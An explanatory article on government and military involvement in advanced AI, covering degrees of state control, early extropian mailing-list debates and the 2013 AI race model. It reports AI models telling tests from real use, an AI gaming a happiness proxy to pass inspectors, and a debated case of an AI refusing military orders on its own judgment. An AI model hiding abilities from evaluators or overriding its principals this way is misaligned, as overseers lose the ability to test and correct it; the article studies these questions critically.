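# Military and Government Involvement in Developing Advanced AI

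## What state involvement means and why it is disputed

Governments and armed forces take part in developing artificial intelligence (AI) in many ways, from buying finished products to running laboratories. The choice becomes harder once officials believe that AI will soon be able to do nearly all intellectual work about as well as people, a level called artificial general intelligence (AGI). They can buy AGI from the companies that make it, regulate those companies, direct their work, or own them. They can also build a system themselves, alone or with other states, or leave development to the market, which some writers think is best.

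The dispute is about power as well as cost and efficiency. Unlike a fighter jet or a vaccine, which does one job, AGI could do research, write software, plan military operations and run much of a bureaucracy, so whoever directs its development may gain power in many other areas. This is a reason for elected governments to take charge, but also a reason to fear any government that does.

### Basic concepts

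AGI is a level of ability, and there is no agreed test for whether a system has reached it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people in every area of thought. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. AI that could do AI research might shorten the time between AGI and superintelligence, though nobody knows by how much.

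Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term to cover behaviour, goals and values, with the current emphasis on behaviour. Behaviour is easier to observe than goals, but it can mislead. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. A well-aligned system would also carry out a dictator's orders as reliably as an elected government's, because alignment leaves open whose aims the system pursues.

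A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time. Its most valuable secret is usually the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Training takes huge computing centres, but the result is a set of files, and anyone who copies them has the model. Some companies let anyone download the weights, and these models are called "open-weight".

A developer with a large enough head start, or a state that controlled such a developer, might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead that lets its holder dominate all rivals. People who take this possibility seriously think of AI that designs weapons or breaks into computer networks faster than anyone can respond. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) argues in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that very fast economic growth in one country could also open a gap in military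 power.

Private companies build the leading systems of late 2026. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba all released new flagship models within ten days in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). OpenAI had introduced GPT-6 Astra in September with the words "Now in the AGI era", claiming major gains in coding, cybersecurity and scientific research, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says the model reached practical parity with people on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar environments, where it beat a human baseline for efficiency on 96% of the levels. This result on one test is still far from parity in nearly all intellectual work.

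### Degrees of involvement

Each degree of involvement has a real case or a serious proposal behind it.

- Buying: journalists reported in June 2026 that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was using Anthropic's Mythos model to find weaknesses in Chinese networks, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*
- Regulating: President Biden's executive order of 2023 obliged companies to notify the government of plans to train models above 10^26 computing operations and to disclose safety findings, as Hastings-Woodhouse recounts. The Trump administration revoked it in January 2025.
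- Directing: in 2026 US officials imposed a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5, believing that someone had found a way around its safeguards, according to The Cairo Review.
- Owning: the US government has a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.
- Building: the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI in its 2024 report.
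- Joining: *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) contains a plan for a partnership of companies and allied governments under American leadership.

The list runs only roughly from light to heavy involvement, because a government can have strong control over a company without owning it. Lockheed Martin and Boeing belong to private shareholders, and the US government typically has no direct stake in such companies, but Bostrom points out that it controls them more tightly than it does most private firms. It is the main buyer of their weapons, decides who gets a security clearance and what technology foreigners may see, and places its own staff in the plants. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, it can also make a company put government orders first.

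That law might reach much further in AI. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how a president could use it to direct scarce computing power to a government project. Other developers would then be unable to train frontier models, and the state would have something close to nationalisation without buying a share. Experts disagree on whether a president could do this, especially without the backing of Congress or the courts.

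The term "public ownership" can describe shareholdings that give a government a great deal of control or hardly any. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has reportedly suggested that leading AI companies give the US government 5% of their equity, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the federal government to hold 50% of the top American firms, according to R Street, a free-market think tank. President Trump has spoken warmly of a "partnership", as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. With ordinary voting shares, an owner of 5% collects dividends but loses most important votes, while an owner of 50% can block almost anything that goes to a vote.

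The word "nationalisation" also has more than one meaning. R Street's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* divides it into "hard" (outright ownership) and "soft" (equity stakes or wealth-sharing partnerships). It opposes both, arguing that they rest on the false premise that AI is too important to leave to competing firms. "Soft nationalisation" also has a wider and more useful meaning, which is state control of private developers through contracts, security rules, orders or shareholdings, without outright ownership.

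In that wider sense, state involvement can grow in stages. The Cairo Review sketches a likely American sequence. Officials would first require companies to report on their work and submit their models for testing, then require permission for certain training runs or releases. Later they would work inside the companies' operations, with classified development and a government claim on chips and electricity. They would seize companies only if these measures failed or after a crisis. Chinese officials already have more of these tools, including model registration, state purchasing, the allocation of computing power and Communist Party channels into firms, so they have less need to take legal ownership.

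### Military and civilian involvement

A defence ministry can buy AI from developers, fund research or run a project itself, and its power differs greatly between these roles. As a customer, it chooses among products that others have designed, and its influence comes from the terms of the contract. The developer can refuse those terms, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. Frontier developers also sell to businesses and the public, so they depend less on a defence ministry's business than makers of fighter jets do.

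A ministry that funds research decides which problems get money. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (then ARPA), did this for university AI laboratories from the 1960s, while the scientists ran the laboratories themselves and published much of their work. A ministry that operates a project hires the staff, sets the timetable, decides who may know what and keeps the finished system, as the US Army did in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. An objection to one role may not apply to the others. For example, a scientist who refuses to work in secret has reason to object to a project run by the military, but little reason to object to a military grant for open research.

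A single ministry can also be both buyer and shareholder. The Senate's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would let a Pentagon office buy stakes in suppliers of minerals, chemicals and batteries, according to the Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill*. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former head of the Congressional Budget Office, has asked who would get the contract if the Pentagon owned stock in one supplier and a competitor offered a better price. The bill's list does not include AI firms. If it did, the conflict of interest would affect safety as well as prices, since officials might hesitate to delay a risky model whose sales raised the value of the state's shares.

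Civilian involvement also varies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, evaluates companies' models by voluntary agreement. European governments jointly run CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, and several writers want a similar body for AI. Publishing research and reassuring other countries may be easier for a civilian project. But outsiders can infer little about what a system can do from the fact that civilians are in charge of it. Bostrom observes that AGI that nobody designed for war could still help to plan campaigns, manage supplies, operate drones, speed up weapons research and attack networks. A rival country's military leaders would probably worry about those abilities whichever ministry funded the project.

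### Four questions

Most disagreements about the role of the state come down to control, secrecy, racing and misuse.

Control means deciding when to train a larger model, when to release it and whom to deny access. Legal ownership does not settle who makes these decisions. The Cairo Review names three parties that might decide on release: the company that built the model, the cloud provider that hosts it, and the government, which is responsible for national security. In 2026 American law had no settled procedure for choosing among them.

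Secrecy concerns who may know about the system. The weights are the obvious thing to hide, but a project can also hide its methods, its test results or its existence. The need to protect weights is among the strongest arguments for state involvement. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that the research organisation RAND found that without government help, it may be impossible to stop well-resourced states from stealing them.

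A race is a contest in which developers or states put speed ahead of other aims because they fear that a rival will finish first. A government could ease a domestic race by merging its developers into a single project, since they would no longer be competing with each other and might spend more time on safety. But a national project could also start a worse race abroad, because foreign governments may see it as a threat to their security and sovereignty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* considers these effects in comparing national, allied and corporate projects. It ranks national projects as the most secure against theft, followed by allied and then corporate ones. It rates an allied project above a national one on legitimacy, provided that several democratically accountable governments form it.

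Advanced AI could be misused by the people who lawfully control it, as well as by thieves and terrorists. AGI could automate intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and much of an army's work, and Bostrom warns that this could lend itself to coups. Rulers have always needed many people to do this work, and those people could refuse. Company executives with the same system would have some of the same opportunities for misuse, so keeping the state out would not eliminate the risk.

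Solving one problem can worsen another. If a government puts a project behind military security to keep the model's weights from a rival, outside researchers can't examine the system either. If the project's staff then overlook a dangerous fault, or notice it and keep quiet, no independent critic can warn about it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

No government is publicly known to have run a frontier AI project, so nobody can compare the results of a state programme with those of a private one. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm. For now, the debate relies on several imperfect kinds of evidence.

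Informal argument can reveal a hidden premise or a danger that nobody had considered, but it cannot establish how likely the danger is. People also easily mistake a vivid story for a probable one.

Bostrom asks how unequally the world would share AGI if the United States nationalised it. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone holds the same share and approaches 1 when one person holds everything. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's people, so if each held an equal share and everyone else held nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or roughly 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide ownership of company shares and infers that nationalisation would be more unequal. The arithmetic is correct, but the figure for company shares is a rough estimate, and the comparison treats a citizen's vote and an investor's share as the same sort of influence. Someone who thinks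 that governments treat foreigners better than companies treat people without shares could accept these figures and still reject the conclusion that nationalisation would be more unequal.

When a group of states set up Intelsat to build a global satellite network, the Soviet Union and other socialist countries built Intersputnik. A joint project can therefore leave rivals outside it. It is unclear whether an AGI project would do the same, because AI may well help its owners design better AI, an advantage that satellites did not offer. Writers also choose which cases to cite, and they recall famous successes more readily than little-known failures.

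Surveys record what people say they expect or want. Answers can change with the wording of the questions, and a specialist in machine learning may know little about how armies or ministries behave. In exercises, participants play presidents, generals or company heads. This shows how people behave in a simulation and can reveal a misunderstanding that no planner foresaw. Exercises are much weaker evidence of how often that misunderstanding would happen in reality, because the designer wrote the rules and the participants do not risk the losses that real leaders would.

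Strategic analysts most often go wrong when judging a rival's intentions. American analysts often take Beijing's steering of its AI companies as proof that the state has effectively nationalised them. Chinese analysts read the presence of Anthropic engineers at the NSA as a sign that Washington will override any company's ethical objections. The Cairo Review considers both readings incomplete.

Governments' recent conduct is the most direct evidence of how they might handle AGI, but much of it is secret, and officials may handle AGI differently from today's models. Governments also announce actions before carrying them out. Around the start of December 2026, CBS News reported, based on a Cato Institute count, that the US government had amassed stakes in 41 companies. Cato's November breakdown listed 15 of those deals as closed, four as partly closed and 22 as announced but not closed.

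## The early debates among extropians and Singularity writers

The argument over whether governments should build AGI began among enthusiasts, long before any company came close to building it. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, many of them wrote to the Extropians list, an email forum for people who hoped that technology would greatly extend human life and abilities. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) calls the list the birthplace of today's transhumanist futurism. A second list, SL4, was for people who already took superintelligence seriously and wanted to discuss how to create it. The posts are informal, often hasty and sometimes rude. Few of the writers claimed to know how a defence ministry works, but several of their disagreements remain unresolved.

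Much of the discussion centered on Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist in his early twenties and a research fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which began work in 2000. He used "Singularity" to mean the creation of intelligence greater than human. He hoped to reach it with a seed AI, an AI built to improve its own design until it exceeds human intelligence. A seed AI that remained benevolent as it grew would be a Friendly AI.

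Two earlier writers had treated dangerous technology as a competition. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler expected molecular machines and advanced AI to bring enormous military power. He argued that a country that gave up the research by itself would leave the lead to others, and that a worldwide ban would be very hard to verify. He wanted democracies to cooperate, stay ahead and use their lead for defence. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge was more fatalistic in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He wrote that every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

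### Keeping governments out

In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), Yudkowsky set 2010 as the target date for a seed AI and said that 2005 would be better. He was in a hurry because he feared that warfare with nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, and he thought a benevolent superintelligence offered the best protection. Politicians appear in the plan mainly as a possible cause of delay. The easiest route required rich supporters in Silicon Valley, sympathetic programmers and "no interference from politicians". If officials tried to regulate AI, Yudkowsky wanted supporters to oppose the rules and, if that failed, evade them. He thought the United States was unlikely to pass a complete and enforceable ban, but he could imagine lesser laws pushing the project to Australia or even China.

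Fear of government also influenced the engineering. Yudkowsky had once planned to run the final program on many computers across the internet, but he dropped the idea largely because it would attract public protest and legislation. A private project can therefore have reasons to avoid attention other than military security. After the Singularity Institute opened, he also gave up on open-source development in favour of a private research team, but he did so because he had come to think that a seed AI would need fewer resources. He briefly considered whether it was right to leave ordinary people out, and decided that the question was "somewhat moot" because they would hear about the Singularity anyway.

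That autumn he defended this position against Eugen Leitl, a list member interested in molecular circuitry. Leitl had written that he would use nuclear weapons on individual AI facilities if they posed a convincing threat to humanity. Yudkowsky (2000) replied in *Eugene's nuclear threat* that the ability to create an AI was a better qualification for judging it than the ability to use force. He argued that voting and laws make sense where people must go on living together, but that the first superintelligence would be a single engineering decision, and more politics would only reduce the chance of a good outcome. Within the hour, Yudkowsky (2000) added in *Re: Eugene's nuclear threat* that good intentions were not enough without competence, but that any system of coercion would still make matters worse.

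A single decision does differ from a repeated one, but the difference supports less than Yudkowsky concluded. If a mistake is irreversible, nobody can learn from it and do better next time. That is a reason to want highly competent people in charge, but also to have someone else check their work before they switch the system on.

Yudkowsky objected to Leitl's alternative because anyone who feared a technology could claim the same right to kill the people developing it. In the same thread, Leitl (2000) accepted that errors were unavoidable. He advised getting several opinions before a strike but gave no other rule for deciding whose fears should count. Brian Atkins (2000), the director of the Singularity Institute, pointed out that the world had no "Turing Police", a term from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, to control AI. Leitl replied that perhaps it should have.

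Atkins also passed on a message from Ben Goertzel, who was building an AI system called Webmind. Goertzel feared evil people using AI more than AI with evil purposes of its own. He considered a global authority that would let only compassionate AI onto the internet, but rejected it as unworkable because nobody owns the internet. He hoped instead that compassionate AI systems would refuse to deal with selfish ones, though he admitted they might have trouble telling them apart.

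*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a nearly book-length account of how to design a benevolent AI, includes a chapter on policy. Its contents page marks regulation and relinquishment (giving up the research) with minus signs and "selective support" with a plus sign.

### Secret projects and smart weapons

Other extropians worried less about officials stopping AI than about officials building it in secret. This was an old fear on the list. De Vries (2002), in *Re: Thinking About Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, quotes a 1996 message in which James Daugherty assumed that the first AI would be a top-secret American project and expected the government to kill anyone else who got close.

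In *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, Poley (2000) said he had read that the US military was spending millions on AI. He thought a race between armed forces could be a nightmare, with machines working on military science 24 hours a day. Less than three hours later, he compared building advanced AI to the Moon landing as it looked in 1960. He believed that public knowledge was enough to start and that ten years and tens or hundreds of billions of dollars would probably finish the job. He listed four unsolved problems: recognising objects in cluttered scenes, understanding speech over background noise, answering questions about written text, and conversing as well as a person. He added that some military or private budget might already have paid for the solutions, since no first-rate military could ignore the opportunity. Samantha Atkins (2000) was sceptical. She expected to wait at least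 two decades, because machines as complex as a human brain would need a new kind of hardware and software would not "magically come together".

In October 2000, J. R. Molloy suggested that outsiders might never hear of a human-level AI, because whoever had it could use it to breed a more valuable system and would have little interest in announcing the first. Spudboy100 (2000), in *Re: Eliezer S. Yudkowsky' whopper*, answered that secret military work had produced little beyond a few aircraft, while companies needed publicity to win customers. Molloy (2000) pointed out that DARPA was funding the Golem Project, robotics research at Brandeis University, and called this the visible part of an iceberg.

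No evidence could count against Molloy's iceberg claim, because he can infer that DARPA is hiding projects whether or not it funds any openly. The agency did advertise some of its boldest aims. Computerworld's *Good Morning, Dave* (2002) reported that DARPA was inviting proposals for a "cognitive system" that would reason, learn from experience and explain itself. Molloy's point about incentives is stronger, because a developer that can use its AI to build better AI has less need to sell it. Private companies now sell systems that handle all four of Poley's problems well, but this took more than twice as long as he had allowed.

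On SL4, the discussion of armies was more practical. In March 2001 Jimmy Wales, who had co-founded Wikipedia two months earlier, argued that machine intelligence would become cheap within 20 or 30 years and would matter "all the way up the chain" of command. He imagined, for example, a heavy machine gun that timed its shots to hit enemies and miss friends.

Rogers (2001), in *Re: Military applications of SI*, thought that Wales misunderstood what limits weapons. The most advanced American systems for telling targets apart ran on old, slow processors, which could already issue directions faster than machinery could respond, so progress came from stronger materials and better mechanical design. He thought the gun would also fail, because soldiers often can't distinguish friend from enemy even at arm's length, and an enemy might wear the wrong uniform, or hide his weapon and pass for a civilian.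 Rogers expected machines to go on evaluating sensor data, controlling fire and giving advice, as they already did, while people pulled the trigger. If AI did become as capable as Wales supposed, so much else would change that current military doctrine would be obsolete.

Rogers was persuasive about the gun but said little about an army's other work, such as gathering intelligence, planning campaigns and attacking computer networks, which the strength of steel does not limit. The NSA's reported use of a commercial model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks is closer to what Wales had in mind than Wales's own example was.

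### Who slows down first

By June 2002 Leitl and Yudkowsky were arguing about restraint rather than bombing. Leitl did not trust any human to build a self-improving AI. He wanted to delay it until people could copy their minds into computers (known as uploading) and so keep pace with it.

Yudkowsky (2002) replied in *Re: fluffy funny or hungry beaver?* that a slowdown would hold back nonprofit and university research before commercial research, commercial research before military research, and liberal democracies before rogue states. Leitl had wanted to treat enforcement as a separate question, but Yudkowsky considered it central, arguing that if enforcement could be set aside, one might as well vote to ban every risk to human survival.

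He did not explain his order in detail, but it is plausible. Universities and charities rely on public goodwill and publish much of what they do, so they would feel the pressure early. Companies can resist for longer. A military laboratory can continue in secret, protected by the government that would have to stop it. The first to comply may therefore be the groups that other people would most like to see succeed.

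Whether this makes restraint a mistake depends on how far apart the competitors are. Suppose a university group would build AGI in 10 years and a military laboratory in 14. If restraint delays only the university, a three-year delay would give it three more years to work on safety and still let it finish first, but a five-year delay would let the military laboratory finish first. Nobody on the list knew the real gap. Military laboratories also hire university graduates, read published papers and buy commercial chips, so a slowdown in open research would probably slow them too.

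Rafal Smigrodzki, who sympathised with Leitl but thought that Yudkowsky was right, asked how many police, soldiers and laws a delay would require. Leitl (2002), in *Re: Fluffy bunnies and the FAI*, offered a rough programme:

- make vendors liable for insecure software, so that a runaway AI would find fewer computers to take over;
- monitor network traffic and build ways to cut off parts of the network;
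- track published research, hardware purchases and competent AI researchers;
- confine dangerous research to facilities with strict rules of containment.

He did not think that this guaranteed safety, only that it would reduce the risk at a tolerable cost.

Smigrodzki (2002) believed that governments were capable of such surveillance but not frightened enough to attempt it. He expected an ordinary desktop computer to match the hardware of a human brain by 2020. After that, governments would have to monitor every computer and programmer in the world, including those in China and Russia, which would require either political union with those countries or a nuclear war against them. Without political unification, he argued, competition between states would lead well-funded military laboratories to build superhuman AI long before any terrorist could.

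The two men made different assumptions about computing power. Leitl replied (2002) that no team could write an AI by hand. The only other method he knew was to evolve one by brute force, which would take an enormous amount of hardware. He thought a facility of that size would be impossible to miss, as would the sudden absence of leading researchers from public life. He took his model from the rules for genetic engineering with dangerous pathogens, which also requires trained experts, large facilities and special supplies.

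Leitl was wrong about the method but closer on the hardware, since training a leading model now takes a huge computing centre rather than a desktop. That makes private developers easier to find and regulate, but it does less to address Smigrodzki's fear of military laboratories. A government that spots a rival's computing centre must still persuade or force the rival to close it, and a government that owns one may exempt it from the rules. Leitl admitted that he had no idea whether human-level AI could come from military laboratories.

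### Yudkowsky's "Military Friendly AI"

Some members of SL4 already did military-funded work. Stephen Reed (2002) worked at Cycorp, which was trying to give computers common sense by encoding it as facts and logical rules, partly in DARPA projects. In *Albus / NIST / RMA*, Reed wrote that AGI might well come out of NIST, the US government's standards laboratory, if the rest of the world did nothing. He also held that a Friendly AI could take part in combat without moral damage. In *Military Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2002) said he would have liked to disagree but could find no grounds in his theory for doing so.

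Yudkowsky argued that a researcher who honestly believes it can be right to serve as a soldier can also honestly ask a young Friendly AI to advise a commander, or even to control a weapon. Killing for apparently good reasons might corrupt a human, but he saw no reason to expect it to corrupt an AI. If the AI later concluded that the war had been unjust, it should recognise the mistake and get over it.

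Yudkowsky then considered a harder case, in which a researcher tells the AI that the war is unjust but that it should fight anyway to keep the funding coming, because it will eventually grow up and save more lives than it took. He thought that only a very alien mind could accept this without moral after-effects, and that an AI was that alien. However, he thought a researcher could permanently damage the AI by telling it something the researcher did not believe, or by giving it bad feedback as it learned to correct its moral errors.

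Yudkowsky imagined that his institute had sold a simple AI for targeting advertisements, and that a customer complained because it would not target cigarette ads. The institute would refund the money and hold an enormous celebration, since the AI would have seen through a bad moral argument by itself. He suspected that a military project whose AI refused to fight a war would respond very differently. Its staff would first override the AI, wasting a chance to encourage its moral judgement. They would probably then invent justifications for the war, and these justifications could damage the AI's ability to repair its own mistakes. If it still refused, they might alter it directly until it obeyed, which he was sure would ruin it as a Friendly AI.

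Yudkowsky thought that commanders might do this because they did not realise that the weapon they had ordered was a mind. Both sides in a war can use the same rifle without difficulty, but if they used copies of the same combat AI and the copies could communicate, he strongly suspected that at least one would stop fighting. He referred to the economist Robin Hanson's work on why fully rational agents cannot agree to disagree. Roughly, if two such agents start from the same assumptions and each knows what the other has concluded, each must treat the other's opinion as evidence and revise its own until they agree. Two copies that also shared the same values would then agree on which side, if either, was in the right. An army could prevent this by stopping the copies from communicating, and would probably do so anyway to guard against enemy deception.

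Yudkowsky wrote that the same danger exists outside the military, in a company or wherever developers answer to a higher authority that cares about something else more than the Singularity. A firm that lost sales because of its AI's scruples would also be tempted to remove those scruples. He said that if someone familiar with the military told him a general could not accept an AI with a conscience, he would take that as a strong reason not to build a seed AI with weapons funding.

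The argument depends on people being able to trust the AI's moral growth. From outside, an AI that refuses an order because it has seen an injustice may look exactly like one that has misunderstood the facts, believed enemy propaganda or acquired the wrong values. Even an AI with good judgment would cause difficulties. Suppose it receives 100 orders, 10 of them unjust, and judges nine out of ten correctly in both groups. It would refuse nine of the unjust orders but also nine of the 90 just ones, so half of its refusals would be mistakes. A commander who always overrode the refusals would carry out nine unjust orders, while one who always accepted them would abandon nine justified operations. In practice, the commander would not know how accurate the AI was.

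Given these doubts, a refusal should prompt an investigation before anyone celebrates it or retrains the AI. But the doubts do not justify a docile tool, which would carry out all 10 unjust orders and remove the check on rulers that human refusal can provide. Yudkowsky was more cautious less than a year later, writing in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003) that a young Friendly AI should not meddle in the real world at all. If it had to, he thought it might as well do what the programmer said, perhaps with a veto of its own, because he would trust the programmer more than the AI during its infancy.

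### Hibbard's case for regulation

That remark came in a dispute with Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) accused the Singularity Institute of overlooking politics. He quoted *Creating Friendly AI*, where Yudkowsky predicted that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". Yudkowsky relied instead on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to solve the problems of Friendly AI.

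Hibbard thought that even if researchers had the ideas, wealthy organisations would control the most powerful AI because they would own the computers it ran on, which would cost $5 billion rather than $5,000. He expected companies to give their AI the goal of making profits and governments to give theirs the goal of gaining political and military power. A government might also seize a breakthrough and forbid its discoverers to publish, as he said had happened with cryptography in the 1970s. He thought the only remedy was a strong public movement that pushed elected governments to regulate AI.

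Yudkowsky replied that few people want to destroy the world and that the real danger was an accident. He said that officials who believe AI simply does what its owners tell it will fight over who gives the orders, then build an AI that does not follow them. Anyone who understood AI well enough to make it safe could also make it fair to the whole species, and he found it hard to believe that such a person would use the skill for something "small and mean". He also doubted that government workers could look at a design and tell whether it was safe. He said he could not write guidelines that would protect a project whose researchers did not understand enough to write them themselves.

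The doubt about inspectors was reasonable in 2003 and still is. The confidence in the builders was unreasonable, because technical skill does not make people generous and even a generous engineer may work for an ungenerous employer.

In his reply of 26 May, Hibbard (2003) quotes Goertzel, who thought the disagreement was about how quickly AI would improve. If AI improves gradually, there is time for regulation and careful review by other scientists, but there may not be if one project makes a radical discovery and its AI then rapidly improves itself. Hibbard expected years or decades between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, long enough for the public to become frightened and for politicians to act. He also thought secrecy was unlikely to last in a society as open as the United States, with its many whistle-blowers. Yudkowsky was thinking of rapid self-improvement. He conceded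 that he might regard the issue as ordinary politics for slower systems whose effects officials could understand and voters disagreed about.

He then challenged Hibbard to name one regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity. He said no supporter of regulation had yet done so. In his answer of 29 May, Hibbard (2003) proposed that any machine that learns and can perform at least N mathematical operations a second must have human happiness as its only initial goal. He guessed that N should be 10^15. Experts in human behaviour would train a separate program to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language. Uses such as weather forecasting could get exemptions.

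In the strict version, only a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project could build such machines. It could include private contractors and several competing designs, and the National Academies would oversee the reviews. Police would use informers and track purchases of computing power to find illegal projects. Powerful chips would stop working in large clusters without an inspection certificate. Treaties would forbid the military use of learning machines above the limit, and an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would coordinate inspections. In the looser version, private projects could also get licences if they accepted inspectors in their design teams and proved to the inspectors that their designs complied.

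Hibbard's number is outdated. A single Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022, performs about 10^15 low-precision operations a second, so his limit would now apply to individual chips. But his idea of using computing power as the trigger reappeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which counted the total operations used in training rather than the speed of the machine. A machine running at Hibbard's limit would need about 3,000 years to reach the order's threshold of 10^26 operations.

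Yudkowsky at once identified a more serious fault in the happiness rule, in a passage that Hibbard (2003) quotes in his reply of 30 May. An AI that seeks the outward signs of happiness could get them by drugging people, or by replacing people with vast numbers of tiny mannequins. It would appear to work properly until it was strong enough to do this, so government inspectors would judge it safe and approve it. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes this problem look less hypothetical than it did in 2003. Hibbard answered that intelligence is essentially the use of a model of the world to predict long-term effects. But if the AI has the wrong goal, better prediction will only make it better at reaching that goal.

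In a post of 29 May, Yudkowsky (2003) made the broader claim that Congress was incapable of understanding how little it knew, and that democracy conferred an illusion of infallibility. One bad rule does not prove that a legislature can't write a good one. Hibbard reasonably replied that government had employed many very smart people, including those on the Manhattan Project, and that under his scheme the designers would have to convince the regulators. He also freely admitted that professionals would need to improve his draft.

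He was less convincing about who would control the government. He warned that governments would build AI to gain political and military power, yet he proposed making one of them the only legal developer and relied on public pressure to keep it honest. If that pressure faded, or if officials hid the important decisions, his plan would leave the most dangerous technology with the kind of institution he distrusted.

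Yudkowsky's position also had a gap, which Hibbard (2006) raised in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He asked whether the Singularity Institute intended to build AI first and take over the world before governments had time to react, and if not, how it would get everyone else to use its design. Supporting careful researchers does not answer the second question, because it leaves careless ones free to carry on.

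### From mailing lists to papers

Around the end of the decade, the same questions began to appear in papers. In *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions* (2009), Carl Shulman considered whether states might agree to restrain AI that could rapidly improve itself. States would have a reason to cheat, because the first to succeed might gain overwhelming power, but also a reason to cooperate, because a failure could harm every country. Smigrodzki had assumed that only political unification could stop military laboratories, but Shulman's approach allows for an agreement between rivals, provided they can check whether the others are complying.

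John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, agreed with Vinge that prohibition would fail. In *Accelerating AI* (2010), he argued that computing power is so central to military technology that regulating AI research would empower the worst nations. He proposed instead that the United States fund civilian research into Friendly AI, which would make Yudkowsky's "selective support" a task for the state.

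In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), Brian Tomasik thought there was a decent chance that governments would be the first to build AGI. Hostility between them could lead to more risk-taking and errors of judgement, so he thought work on international cooperation in general might make AI safer. Also in 2013, other researchers published a mathematical model of how an AI arms race might affect safety.

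Some of the early claims can already be judged. The target date of 2010 passed without a seed AI, and the leading systems came from companies that advertise them rather than from a secret military laboratory. Leitl's belief that large projects cannot be kept secret can be compared with the record of secret state programmes. Testing Yudkowsky's claim about slowing down would require seeing which laboratories stop when governments or the public demand restraint, and whether military work continues. His prediction about commanders can be tested against what defence officials do when a supplier or its AI refuses a task. Nobody can yet test his claim that combat would leave a Friendly AI unharmed, because nobody knows how to confirm that an AI is Friendly.

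## What mathematical models of AI races show

A mathematical model of a race shows what would follow if developers had certain aims and choices. It can't show that real developers have them, and most of the numbers in such models are assumed rather than measured. Models are still useful because they make assumptions explicit and because some of their results are hard to guess.

### The 2013 model

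Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In their model, n teams compete to build the first AI, which they expect to be extremely powerful. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score finishes first, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

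Suppose one team has a capability of 1.5 and chooses a safety level of 0.9, while its rival has a capability of 1.2 and chooses 0.4. Subtracting safety from capability gives scores of 0.6 and 0.8. The weaker team wins by taking fewer precautions, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

A team can add at most 1 to its score by dropping its precautions. This makes little difference when µ is large, because capabilities then vary widely, but when µ is close to 0 the teams are nearly equal in capability and the winner depends on how many precautions each team drops.

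A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows any capability, including its own. All the teams face the same decision and choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose that one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

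- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so it gains εse/µ.
- It might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. This costs it ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain from cutting corners equals the loss, so se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en). This holds when µ is below en, and the risk of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en). When µ is en or more, cutting corners does not benefit a team, so every team chooses s = 1 and the risk is 0. More teams or more enmity increase the risk, and a larger µ reduces it.

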